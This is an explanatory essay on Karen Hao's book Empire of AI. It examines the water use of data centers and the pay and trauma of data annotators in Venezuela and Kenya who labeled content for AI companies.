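# Karen Hao's Empire of AI on the labor and environmental costs of AI

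## What the book argues about who pays for AI

*Empire of AI* is a 2025 book by the American journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and the people whose labor, land, energy and water go into AI models. Hao argues that OpenAI and its rivals work much as colonial empires did, taking what they need from communities too weak to refuse, while most of the gains go elsewhere. The book became a bestseller and won the National Book Critics Circle Award for Nonfiction, according to Penguin Random House's page for it.

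Hao has a degree in mechanical engineering from MIT and worked in the tech industry before she became a reporter. She was senior editor for AI at MIT Technology Review and then covered American and Chinese tech companies for the Wall Street Journal. She also wrote the first major profile of OpenAI. Deck (2025), in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, reports that the company then refused to speak to her for three years and later withdrew an invitation to interview staff at its headquarters for the book. Her account of the company therefore relies on documents and on people willing to talk. Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, reports that she conducted about 300 interviews with about 260 people, around 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff.

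Much of the book is corporate history, and Deck complains that the office intrigue often obscures the argument about empire. Most of the evidence on labor and the environment is in two chapters. "Disaster Capitalism" is about data workers, among them Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for piecework platforms, and Kenyans who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama. The Australian Book Review found the chapter's stories hard to forget. Chapter 12, "Plundered Earth", covers the environment, including residents' fights against Google's plans for data centers in Chile and Uruguay.

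### From scaling to empire

The argument begins with a technical choice, scaling, which means improving AI models mainly by using more data, more computing power and larger models. Hao told Hendrix that the London lab DeepMind was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that matches human intelligence in all areas, before OpenAI existed. In her account, OpenAI, unlike DeepMind, treated AGI as a race and assumed that it needed enormous resources, and everyone else followed.

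Hao told The Intercept (2026), which is suing OpenAI over training data, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 250 gigawatts of data centers by 2033, which he estimates would cost $10 trillion. That is about 45 times New York City's average power use of roughly 5.5 gigawatts. She says much of the power will come from fossil fuels. Utilities are keeping coal plants open past their retirement dates, and in Memphis, Tennessee, 35 methane turbines power Elon Musk's Colossus supercomputer and pollute a community that has long had bad air.

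Scaling also needs people, which is easier to miss. Data annotators label images, text or video by hand so that a model can learn from the examples. A model learns to spot pedestrians from thousands of street photographs in which people have outlined them. A content filter learns to detect violent, sexual or hateful text from passages that people have read and sorted. Companies can collect raw text from the internet automatically, but they still need people to label the examples for these tasks.

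Hao told Hendrix that from 2019 on she kept finding companies from rich countries that went to poorer ones to hire cheap labor out of their users' sight, or to gather data where privacy laws were weak and penalties few. For example, facial recognition companies, criticized because their products worked less well on dark skin, went to South Africa to collect images of Black people's faces. Her reporting grew into a series on "AI colonialism" for MIT Technology Review, which included an early version of Fuentes's story, *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe*. She sees the same imbalance of power in where data centers are built. In the United States, most go to rural communities that struggle even to find out what is being built, and communities in poorer countries have even less leverage.

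This step in the argument is stronger for labor than for data centers. A firm that hires annotators in a country in economic crisis is plainly there for the low wages. A data center needs land, electricity and network connections, so a company may choose a site for those reasons and benefit from weak opposition only incidentally.

The gains, meanwhile, go to the countries where the companies are based. In *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), an interview for India's AI summit, Hao says that poorer countries supply data, minerals and labor, and that the result always strengthens the economies of the rich ones. She makes this argument most sharply about pay. OpenAI gives some researchers packages worth millions while annotators earn a few dollars, and she told Hendrix that the reason for the gap is purely ideological. That is an overstatement, because employers pay more for scarce skills and less where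 people have few other jobs to choose from, which explains part of the gap without ideology. This does not make the annotators' wages fair, and a company with OpenAI's money could pay them more.

From these pieces Hao assembles the comparison. In a passage of the book that appears on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, she calls empire the only metaphor she has found that captures what these companies are. To The Intercept she named four parallels:

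- Companies take resources that belong to others, including writers' work and people's private photographs.
- They exploit large amounts of labor.
- They control knowledge, since they employ or fund most AI researchers.
- They justify all of it with a civilizing mission against an evil rival, which for OpenAI was once Google and is now China.

Hao's list varies slightly. In *Why AI Companies Are 'Modern-Day Empires'* (Kuo, 2025), she counted five features, with the rivalry and the mission as separate items. Her closest historical match is the British East India Company, a private trading firm that came to rule India before the British state took over.

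Hao does limit her analogy between AI companies and empires. The University of Virginia's *Where the 'Empire of AI' is Leading Us* reports a talk in which she said that AI companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as the old empires. She also says they move faster than the British Empire, which was limited to the speed of ships.

Hao's concession about violence matters more than she acknowledges. Empires took labor and land by force, whereas annotators sign up and governments grant permits, so the comparison depends on how free those choices are. Andy Masley, who runs Effective Altruism DC, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, thinks they are free enough. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) suggests seeing a data center abroad as part of a simple trade, in which a country gives up some water and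 gets an industry it can tax. Hao's answer, in *Data Rich*, is that poorer countries offer their people, minerals and data because colonialism left them with little else to bargain with. If she is right, consent alone does not settle whether the comparison with empire holds. But the same would be true of a garment factory or a copper mine, so her criticism would apply to the world economy at least as much as to AI.

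### Whether the costs are avoidable

Hao does not oppose all AI. She compares the word "AI" to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets, and told The Intercept that the industry advertises the benefits of the bicycle while it builds the rocket. In an interview with the climate outlet Drilled, she said that before ChatGPT, researchers were moving in the opposite direction, toward "tiny AI" that needs little data. Models built for one task learn from small, carefully chosen data sets, use little energy, and don't require anyone to read the worst content on the internet to make them safe.

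One of Hao's examples is the nonprofit Climate Change AI, which lists uses such as fitting more renewable power into the grid and cutting the energy demand of buildings, mostly with techniques that are about a decade old. Another is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand. It held decades of recordings in te reo Māori, a language that colonial policy had almost wiped out, and too few fluent speakers had time to transcribe them. So the station built its own speech recognition tool. It asked its community at every stage whether people wanted the tool, and it promised never to give the recordings to big technology companies. Hao also cites Masakhane, a group that builds language tools by and for Africans. Local control matters to her here at least as much as size. "The only way to develop decolonial AI systems is to be local," she told Mahale in August 2026, in *Karen Hao on how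 the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource extraction*.

These cases are good evidence that small models can do particular jobs well and cheaply, but poor evidence for the much bigger claim Hao made to The Intercept, that the present scale is "totally technically unnecessary". A Māori transcription tool cannot write software or answer questions about tax law. To dismiss large models, Hao also has to argue, as she did to Drilled, that their benefits are very unclear and do not justify the costs. That is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was when she was reporting the book, because the models can now do much more.

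Some of her remedies don't depend on it, though. In Virginia she called for minimum wages and humane conditions for data workers, and strong rules on privacy and transparency. A company could meet all of these demands and still build very large models.

### How much water AI uses

Critics have challenged Hao's facts most strongly on water. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study led from the University of California, Riverside, describes in detail the two ways data centers use it.

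The first is cooling, because nearly all the electricity that servers draw turns into heat. Many operators remove this heat with cooling towers. Water absorbs the heat, then some of the water evaporates in the tower and the rest recirculates. Minerals build up with each cycle, so after 3 to 10 cycles the operator drains the water and adds fresh water. The fresh water has to be clean to keep pipes from clogging and bacteria from growing, and it is often drinking water.

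Data centers also use water indirectly, through the electricity they consume, because most power plants that run on heat need water for cooling. Dry coolers use no water at the data center, but they typically need more power, so part of the water use moves to the power plant.

Two measures apply to all of this. Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, including what later goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. At a cooling tower the two are close, since about 80 percent of the water withdrawn evaporates. At a power plant they are far apart:

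| | Withdrawal | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| US power generation, average per kilowatt-hour | 43.8 liters | 3.1 liters |
| AI worldwide in 2027, projected | 4.2–6.6 billion cubic meters | 0.38–0.60 billion cubic meters |
| The same projection in gallons | 1.1–1.7 trillion | 100–158 billion |

Li and colleagues start from an outside estimate that AI will use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2027. Dividing their totals by that gives about 49 liters of water withdrawn per kilowatt-hour, and the average American power supply accounts for nearly 44 of those liters. So the vast majority of the water in their totals passes through power plants and goes back.

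In the first edition, Hao gave the withdrawal figure as the amount of water AI "could consume", which overstated consumption by a factor of about eleven. The previous sentence was about the "potable—yes, potable—water" that cools servers, so a reader would naturally think that more than a trillion gallons of drinking water could be permanently lost.

Masley pointed this out in November 2025. He was right about the verb, and right that the passage misleads about drinking water, which he put at roughly 3 percent of Hao's number. His calculation is shaky, though, because it compares a projection of on-site consumption at all US data centers in 2028, for AI or not (150 to 280 billion liters), with worldwide withdrawal for AI in 2027. A sounder calculation also gives a low figure. In Li and colleagues' breakdown for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, about 13 percent of consumption happens on site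 at the US average, which would make on-site consumption about 1 percent of the withdrawal figure.

Masley goes too far when he describes the returned water as unaffected. Hao replied in The Intercept that it can come back warmer and more polluted. Li and colleagues also consider withdrawal worth measuring because it shows how hard different users compete for the same source. Masley also objects that their study's off-site figures count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs but give no credit for the rain those reservoirs catch. If he is right, even the consumption estimate is too high.

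On December 17, Hao (2025) published two changes to the book. One corrected a comparison for Google's planned data center in Cerrillos, Chile, that was off by a factor of 1,000. The other reworded the global estimate, which now states that AI demand could "use" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of "predominantly fresh" water and explains that the total includes water used to generate electricity. She thanked Masley, and he commended her the next day, though he still disagreed with her on some background points. The new paragraph is accurate, but it still leaves out the smaller figure for water consumed.

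Researchers also confuse water withdrawal with consumption. *Expert Assessment* (2025) correctly labels the 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic meters as withdrawal but then compares it with Denmark's yearly "consumption". *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) still gives the same figure as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues use by default to mean consumption.

Newer figures suggest that AI uses less water per prompt, but the volume of computing has grown. Google reports about 0.26 milliliters of on-site water for a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant, compared with the 2.2 milliliters that Li and colleagues estimated for a medium-length GPT-3 request. Both figures leave out the water used to generate electricity, which brought the GPT-3 total to nearly 17 milliliters. Li and colleagues also cite a projection that AI servers in the United States alone will use 150 to 300 terawatt-hours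 in 2028. At that level, American water use for AI would exceed their worldwide estimate for 2027.

A global total is a poor guide to harm because water shortages are local. Hao cites a Bloomberg investigation that found two-thirds of new data centers were going to places already short of water. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* reports that the American West and Southwest have roughly 20 percent of the country's servers but about 70 percent of the industry's water scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water where it is scarce. Masley counters that he has not found one place in America where a data center's normal operation has hurt access to water. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, he says data centers account for 0.12 percent of water use and golf courses for 3.8 percent. Those figures are good evidence against blaming data centers for Arizona's water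 crisis, though countywide figures would not show trouble in a single town's supply.

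## Venezuela: paid by the task during an economic collapse

The book's reporting on Venezuela builds on an investigation that Hao and Andrea Paola Hernández, a reporter based in Venezuela, published in MIT Technology Review in April 2022. They interviewed annotators, read messages on a company's chat server for its workers, and opened a worker account to see what the work paid.

Venezuela became a main source of annotators because demand for data labeling grew while the country's economy was collapsing. Around 2017, carmakers such as Volkswagen and BMW began investing billions in self-driving cars because they feared losing out to Tesla and Uber. They needed people to label hours of video frame by frame, with at least 99 percent accuracy. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's general marketplace for small online jobs, could not guarantee that, so the work moved to specialized platforms. Meanwhile, Venezuela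 was going through the worst peacetime economic collapse of any country in nearly 50 years. Hyperinflation made salaries almost worthless, and crime kept many people indoors. But the country had plenty of well-educated people with internet connections, and some still had laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren.

Florian Schmidt, a German researcher who studies the industry, called the timing "a freak coincidence". He spotted it in web traffic data. Julián Posada, a sociologist now at Yale, said in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) that Schmidt showed colleagues a surge of visits from Venezuela that he could not explain, which led Posada to study the country. By mid-2018, an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two platforms, Hive Micro and Spare5, and made up 75 percent of each one's workforce. The number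 who worked regularly was probably much lower, since anyone could sign up and do very little.

### How a piecework platform works

Oskarina Fuentes Anaya joined Appen, an Australian platform whose clients included Google and Facebook, while she was studying oil and gas engineering. In 2022 she showed Hao how it worked:

1. She opens a queue of tasks. Each has a title, an anonymous client number, a number of units (such as images) and a price per unit, usually a few cents. Appen chooses which tasks she sees from signals such as her location, speed and skill, and she has to pass tests to get some of the better-paid work.
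2. She claims a task, sometimes within seconds, before someone else takes it. The client's instructions may be clear, confusing or missing. One task showed a satellite image of a forest and the labels "tree" and "not trees", with no explanation, and every answer she tried came back rejected.
3. As she works, a tally of her earnings rises by pennies. Clients grade the results, some of them harshly. At Scale AI, an American competitor, a second layer of workers usually checks the first, and pay depends on both speed and accuracy.
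4. Once she has $10, she can withdraw it. Workers inside Venezuela then had to change electronic money into local currency on a black market full of scams and high commissions.
5. If Appen suspects cheating, it can suspend her account, and she loses access to new tasks and to any money she has not yet withdrawn.

Appen once suspended Fuentes's account for "dishonest answers". Customer service confirmed that this was an administrative error, but she had to plead for months, in English written with Google Translate, before she got the account back. Christina Golden, an Appen spokesperson, said the company receives thousands of requests a day and that more workers were committing what Appen considers fraud, for example by disguising their location to get the rates paid in richer countries.

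At first the work went well for Fuentes. As a student she made $10 to $15 a week on the side. By the time she graduated, inflation had wiped out the value of the salary in the job offer she was counting on, and in early 2019 she and her husband left for Colombia with enough money for a week of groceries. Soon afterwards doctors diagnosed her with acute diabetes, and she began working full time for Appen from home. She averaged about $70 a week, bought a better laptop to qualify for higher-paid tasks, and quickly earned back the cost.

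Then Spare5 closed to most of its workers, the pandemic began, and more and more people competed for Appen's tasks. Some weeks Fuentes made only $6 to $8, too little to withdraw, while in other weeks a good task brought in $300 within a few hours. She missed one worth $100 because she was out for a walk, and after that she walked only on weekends. A browser extension sounded an alarm when a task arrived, and she left it on at night. She and other Venezuelans also shared links to tasks, so that one worker could claim work that Appen had shown only to another.

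Appen's chief technology officer, Wilson Pang, said the company sets its pay per task according to the local minimum wage, and Golden said it pays above that level. Even if both statements are true, a worker can earn far less than the minimum wage for her day, because Appen pays for finished tasks and Fuentes spent much of her time waiting for new ones.

### The rise and end of Remotasks Plus

Scale AI, founded in 2016 by the 19-year-old student Alexandr Wang, found its workers through a platform called Remotasks. It recruited first in the Philippines and Kenya, then followed its competitors into Venezuela in 2019 after noticing more Venezuelans signing up. Its executives wanted to make the country a hub for labeling lidar data, the three-dimensional laser scans that many self-driving cars use. They offered referral codes and advertised on social media in ways that led people to expect a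 lot of money. Later that year, Uber bought the company behind Spare5 and restricted access to Spare5, and its annotators moved to Remotasks in large numbers.

In early 2020 Scale launched Remotasks Plus, an invitation-only program that promised training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. Scale presented it as a way to help Venezuelans through the crisis. Workers soon complained that the system undercounted their hours. After a few months, Scale stopped paying for any time beyond 60 hours a week, and people on the chat server often complained that their pay was weeks or months late. At the start of 2021 Scale cut the bonuses, and in April it closed the program and told workers it had been an experiment.

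Many workers said they never got their last payment. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale, replied that company records showed no outstanding payments. One worker had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service marked as resolved without paying her. Park also said Scale investigates complaints and may remove people for poor performance or fraud. Ricardo Huggines, a former computer engineer, said Scale removed him because he complained too much about pay and workload.

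When the journalists tested the ordinary Remotasks platform, Hernández worked for two hours, completed a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each, and earned $0.11. Park said that workers in Venezuela averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour, about 16 times her rate. Hernández was a beginner and spent part of the time on training, so her result is a poor guide to normal pay, but it does show what a newcomer could expect to earn in a first session, which the advertising did not. Scale's average is hard to check, but it is in the same range as other evidence. Posada put the lowest pay he found at about 50 cents an hour, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026).

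Posada's interviews with 38 data workers also support the story of a short boom. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) describes a 13-year-old boy who signed up with Hive, labeled street scenes on an old school laptop and earned 18 cents. His parents and sister joined in. On their best day, in December 2020, the family made $20. By the summer of 2021 the pay had collapsed, the hourly program at Remotasks was gone, and the family could not reach Hive's $5 weekly minimum for withdrawals. The companies should be more worried that children did some of this work than about the exact hourly rate.

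The book apparently makes a stronger claim about Scale's motives than the 2022 article does. A reader's summary, *The Dark Side of the AI Revolution Nobody Talks About*, describes a formula in which Scale looks for educated, connected people in desperate need, attracts them with good pay and then lowers it. The recruitment was certainly deliberate by 2019. It is less clear that Scale planned the pay cuts from the start, because the large number of new workers who joined during the pandemic would have pushed pay down anyway.

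### Better than the alternatives?

The standard defense of this work is that people choose it because their other options are worse. Mike Volpi, whose firm had just invested in Scale, told Bloomberg in 2019 that labeling data in an air-conditioned internet café is a better job than pulling a rickshaw. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Venezuela* gives the country's minimum wage as $1.48 a month, so even a few dollars a week can matter a great deal. Fuentes partly agreed. "I've survived because of this platform," she told Hao, and she feared that Appen might one day leave. Posada's family was also grateful.

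This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the work to disappear, and Hao's evidence supports it. Fuentes hoped instead that Appen would become a more traditional employer that recognized that its workers get sick and need health care. She could be grateful for the income and still think the companies treated her badly. In a later text about a film she made with other annotators, she described them as "cheap, disposable labor" for companies that gave them no guarantees or protection.

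The defense also does little to excuse the specific practices workers complained about. A desperate person may reasonably accept 90 cents an hour, but that does not entitle a company to undercount her hours or withhold pay she has earned. In Colombia, Appen paid Fuentes about what she had made at a call center. The main advantage for her was being able to work from home while ill.

It's harder to say how much more the platforms could have paid. Some smaller firms offer stable wages and benefits. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) describes one, DignifAI, which employs Venezuelan migrants and provides psychological support and job training. But Milagros Miceli, who studied two such firms, told Hao and Hernández that this model might improve the lives of 50 workers without changing the industry. Some of these firms also cut wages during the pandemic, because clients could buy labels more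 cheaply elsewhere. So raising pay across the industry would probably require clients to pay more, or rules that bind every supplier.

Workers in Venezuela also suspected that Remotasks treated them worse than people in richer countries. Park replied that Scale sets pay by project and not by geography, but a company that does this can still pay Venezuelans less if it gives them the lower-paid projects. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey in which workers on the same international platforms averaged $4.70 an hour in North America and $1.33 in Africa, partly because clients reserve some of the best-paid tasks for particular countries.

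### The link to scaling

The Venezuelan case supports Hao's argument about cheap labor better than her argument about scaling. The boom began years before ChatGPT, and the carmakers who paid for it were building models that recognize objects on a road. Volkswagen would have needed people to outline pedestrians even if OpenAI had never existed. Large-scale labeling began even earlier. Tubaro and colleagues note that ImageNet, the collection of 14 million images that helped start the current era of AI in the early 2010s, took the work of more than 50,000 people.

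Venezuela's connection to OpenAI runs through the labeling companies. Scale grew on cheap labor for self-driving cars, and by 2022 OpenAI was one of its clients. Hao and Hernández argue that the industry also learned in Venezuela how little it could pay and developed methods it could use elsewhere. By then Scale had expanded across Asia, Africa and the Arabic-speaking countries. Workers on one project in North Africa said Scale had cut their pay by more than a third within months and threatened to ban anyone who took part in "revolutions and protests". Park said the new rates matched those of similar projects.

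The small models that Hao prefers would not necessarily end this kind of work. They often learn from hand-labeled examples too, and a hospital or a power company could buy those labels just as cheaply as a carmaker did.

### Less work for Venezuelans, more for American graduates

By 2025 Fuentes was still on Appen, competing with thousands of others for tasks that paid 5 to 25 cents. Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them* reports that generative AI has made such jobs scarce and badly paid. "Every year, there have been fewer tasks," Fuentes said, in a passage reposted as *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025). She could wait days, weeks or months for a task.

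Research on Latin American annotators has found similar conditions, though some of the evidence is thin. Tubaro and colleagues surveyed 214 Venezuelans in 2021 and 2022, along with workers in Argentina and Brazil, and found widespread hardship despite high levels of education. Mushro (2025), in *From Double to Triple Burden*, surveyed 30 annotators in the region in mid-2025. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71 percent had at least two jobs. Mushro also found Spanish-speaking workers on Outlier, another Scale platform, asking in vain when new projects would start. The sample is tiny, Mushro has ties to the labeling company Sapien AI, and the paper's figure for Venezuela's minimum wage, $2.40 an hour, is clearly wrong. But the shortage of tasks matches what Fuentes described.

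Meta invested $14 billion in Scale and hired Wang to lead its own AI work, as AFP (2025) reported. The industry's demand was moving from simple labels toward expert knowledge, and Hao turned to workers in the United States. In May 2026 she presented a video for the nonprofit More Perfect Union, *I Tracked Down the Hidden Workers Secretly Powering ChatGPT*. One worker, whom she calls Jen, has a doctorate from an Ivy League university and was on food stamps when the contractor Mercor offered her $55 an hour to help train AI. The project ended after two weeks. Mercor offered $45 an hour for the next one and, a few months later, $35, which she took. A later contract paid $101 an hour. She rushed to work 40 hours on it, and it ended the next day.

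Another worker, Ozzy, reviewed violent AI-generated videos for Surge AI and had nightmares for weeks. Surge AI said its platform involves no graphic content, but Hao says documents Ozzy showed her contradict this.

For wider evidence, Hao relies on *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. The study surveyed 160 American data workers found through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. The median wage was $15 an hour, a quarter relied on public assistance, and two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, mostly without pay. Many also valued the flexible hours, especially those with disabilities or relatives to care for.

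Hao says 86 percent "struggled" to meet their financial responsibilities, but the survey found that they worried about meeting them. Vermes's *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People* exaggerates another result much more. In the survey, 22 percent had at some point been homeless because they could not afford housing, but this does not mean that they were homeless while they trained AI.

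Hao says these workers' stories are distinctly similar to those she heard abroad. The sudden endings, the pay cuts and the race to claim good tasks are similar, but the American median pay is about 17 times what Scale reported for Venezuela. The American cases also complicate the comparison with empire, because if a graduate of an elite American university has to accept whatever Mercor offers, her weak bargaining position explains more than her country does. Tim Newman, a labor researcher in the video, similarly says the industry relies on precarious workers "wherever they exist". According to the video, the pressure starts with a few large AI companies that want as much as possible for their money, and hundreds of contractors keep their costs and commitments low to win those companies' business. A California bill introduced in 2026 targets the AI companies and would require labor standards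 for the data work behind any AI tool the state buys.

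## Kenya: filtering violent and sexual text for OpenAI

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi, Kenya. Many of the passages graphically described sexual abuse, violence or self-harm. Sama's employees read and labeled them so that OpenAI could build a content filter.

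Billy Perrigo broke this story in TIME magazine in January 2023 with *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. He drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four anonymous workers who feared for their jobs. Hao and Deepa Seetharaman followed in the Wall Street Journal in July. That month, in the Journal's podcast *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), Hao spoke to workers who gave their names, including Mophat Okinyi, whose story she tells again in the book.

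### How the filter works

GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, had learned from hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Perrigo writes that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand. Other companies had already shown what could happen without a good filter. In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within days because it was posting hateful remarks. OpenAI copied a method that Facebook and other social media companies were already using:

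1. Researchers collect examples. Some of OpenAI's came from the worst parts of the internet, and AI models generated others.
2. Workers read each passage and choose a category and, where needed, a subcategory. Sama had separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and senior workers checked the labels.
3. A model learns from the labeled passages to recognize similar text that nobody has labeled.
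4. The company uses this model to check a chatbot's answers before users see them, and to remove toxic text from the data for future models.

The labeling required judgment. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character's consent was ambiguous, and Perrigo found no answer in the documents. The filter worked best in English, and Hao pointed out in 2023 that people who used ChatGPT in Swahili were more likely to see the kind of text that Kenyans had helped to filter out.

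Scaling is more closely connected to harm in this case than in the Venezuelan one, since OpenAI needed a filter partly because it trained on more text than anyone could check. But Facebook's moderators see similar material because users post it, so large models are not the only reason people do such work. The OpenAI project was also small. Perrigo reported about three dozen workers, and the Wall Street Journal reported about 50. Hao expects demand for this work to last, since users keep finding new ways to misuse chatbots and companies have to update their filters.

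### What the workers earned

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay $12.50 per hour of work. Agents, the most junior workers, made up most of the three teams. They received a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of about $70 for reading explicit material. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' labels, earned more. Richard Mathenge, who led a team, gave a lower figure in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*.

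| Who, and according to whom | Pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, Perrigo | $1.32–$1.44 after tax | 11–12% |
| Quality analysts, Perrigo | up to $2 after tax | up to 16% |
| Workers on the project, Sama | $1.46–$3.74 after tax | 12–30% |
| Workers on the project, The Wall Street Journal | about $1.50–$3.75 | 12–30% |
| Mathenge and his colleagues, TheWrap | about $1, sometimes less | 8% |

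Perrigo's figures for agents are the most convincing because he had seen payslips. Sama declined to tell him which jobs paid close to $3.74. Mathenge may have been thinking of basic pay, since an agent without the bonus would have made less than a dollar an hour.

The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Perrigo's figures are after tax, while minimum wages normally apply before tax, so an agent may have earned about as much as a receptionist. That is still very little pay for spending nine hours a day on descriptions of abuse.

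Sama said the $12.50 rate covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the project's analysts and team leaders, so what remained after the agents' wages was not all profit. If OpenAI paid only for the agents' hours, some of that money went to their supervisors, and the share paid to all workers was higher than 11 percent.

OpenAI told TheWrap it believed it was paying the workers $12.50 an hour, and told the Wall Street Journal it did not know they received only a small part of that. But any client of an outsourcing firm should expect the firm to keep some of the fee. OpenAI could have asked how much, or put a minimum wage in the contracts. Higher pay would have cost it very little. OpenAI says the contracts came to about $150,000 in the end, which would buy 12,000 hours at $12.50. Doubling the workers' take-home pay for that many hours would have cost $16,000 to $24,000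 plus tax, or somewhat more if the 12,000 hours did not include the analysts' time. When Perrigo's article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly talking to investors about a valuation of $29 billion.

Sama and its workers also disagree about the workload. Three employees told Perrigo they were expected to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, with passages ranging from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Sama said it was 70 passages per shift. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 a shift, and nearly eight at 70. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets.

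Low pay at Sama extended beyond this project. For *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023), Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three Sama centers in Kenya and Uganda and heard what they call alarming accounts of low wages. Sama advertises itself as an ethical AI company and says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

### Okinyi's account

Okinyi worked on the team that read sexual content, much of it about children. At first the passages were no more than two sentences long, but later they were five or six paragraphs. He had recently married a neighbor and was devoted to her young daughter. He did not tell his wife what he was reading because he was afraid of scaring her. When he was with the girl, the texts came back to him, so he began to keep his distance from her. He also lost interest in intimacy with his wife.

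One day his wife texted him to bring home fish for dinner. He bought three pieces, one for each of them, and came home to find that she and her daughter had left with all their belongings. She told him that he had changed and that she no longer understood him.

This is Okinyi's account, and his wife declined to comment. Nobody can be sure that the work ended the marriage, but other workers describe similar effects. Alex Kairu, who labeled violent text, had nightmares, became afraid of people and asked his brother to stay with him until he fell asleep. All four of Perrigo's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. Naftali Wambalo, who screened social media content at Sama, said in CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* that what he saw there had hurt his marriage too. These interviews are good evidence that the harm was serious for some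 workers, but they don't show how common it was, because reporters are more likely to meet people who were badly affected.

The workers say Sama's counseling did not help. Okinyi recalled spending a whole day on the texts and then sitting with a counselor who asked how his day had been. Perrigo's interviewees said sessions were rare because of the pressure to work faster, and two said they could only attend in groups. Sama called this incorrect and said licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. A spokeswoman also told the Wall Street Journal that the firm's leaders had not known about the psychological effects. That defense is weak because Sama was paying a bonus on account of the explicit material.

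OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could get individual counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure to explicit content was limited. OpenAI did not tell Perrigo that it had checked whether these protections existed.

Okinyi was still proud of having made ChatGPT safer, but he told Hao that he had asked himself, "Was my input worth what I received in return?"

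### Why the contracts ended early

In February 2022 Sama started a pilot for another OpenAI project, to collect violent and sexual images. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, and a billing document put some in a category illegal under American law. Sama said that OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the pilot began, and that Sama then stopped the pilot and canceled all its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI called the episode a miscommunication and said it had never wanted such images and had not opened them.

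The employees heard other explanations. Human resources staff told them Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such content. Four workers said managers blamed an article TIME had published on February 14 about Sama's moderators for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI. The timing supports the managers' explanation, but it doesn't rule out Sama's, because the image pilot took place in the same month. Sama sells itself as an ethical company, so it had good reason to worry about both the article and the pilot.

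Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months early. Some workers lost their jobs, but most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up almost 30 percent of an agent's combined basic pay and bonus. One worker told Perrigo that the staff responded to the news by saying this work was how they provided for their families. The workers who later organized wanted to keep the work but improve its conditions, as Fuentes did in Venezuela.

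### Organizing, and the end of Remotasks in Kenya

In May 2023, more than 150 workers formed a content moderators' union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In July, Okinyi and three others petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their working conditions and regulate the industry. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that campaigns on technology and justice, supported them.

The following year, workers on Remotasks, Scale AI's piecework platform, lost their income altogether. Okinyi, who had joined Remotasks after leaving Sama, interviewed others and described what happened in *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024). In December 2023 Airtm, which handled their payments, announced that it was investigating money from Remotasks. It then froze accounts and sent funds back to Remotasks, saying workers had obtained them improperly. In March 2024 Remotasks closed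 the workers' accounts. One man could not pay his rent and moved in with a friend, and a father could not pay his sick child's medical bills.

Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* quotes an email that users shared, which gave March 8 as the final day and promised payment. Scale told CBS News that it had paid for all work done in line with its guidelines. But Scale decides who has broken the guidelines, so its statement does not settle the dispute. Ephantus Kanyugi, a former worker, said the platform would close accounts for supposed violations just before payday.

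Michael Geoffrey Asia, who also worked for Remotasks, is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Koebler (2026) met him in Nairobi and reported in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that many labelers still earned only a few dollars a day. In an earlier job, Asia labeled pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day. He then worked a second shift as the human behind an AI companion, writing sexual messages to lonely people under invented identities. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress.

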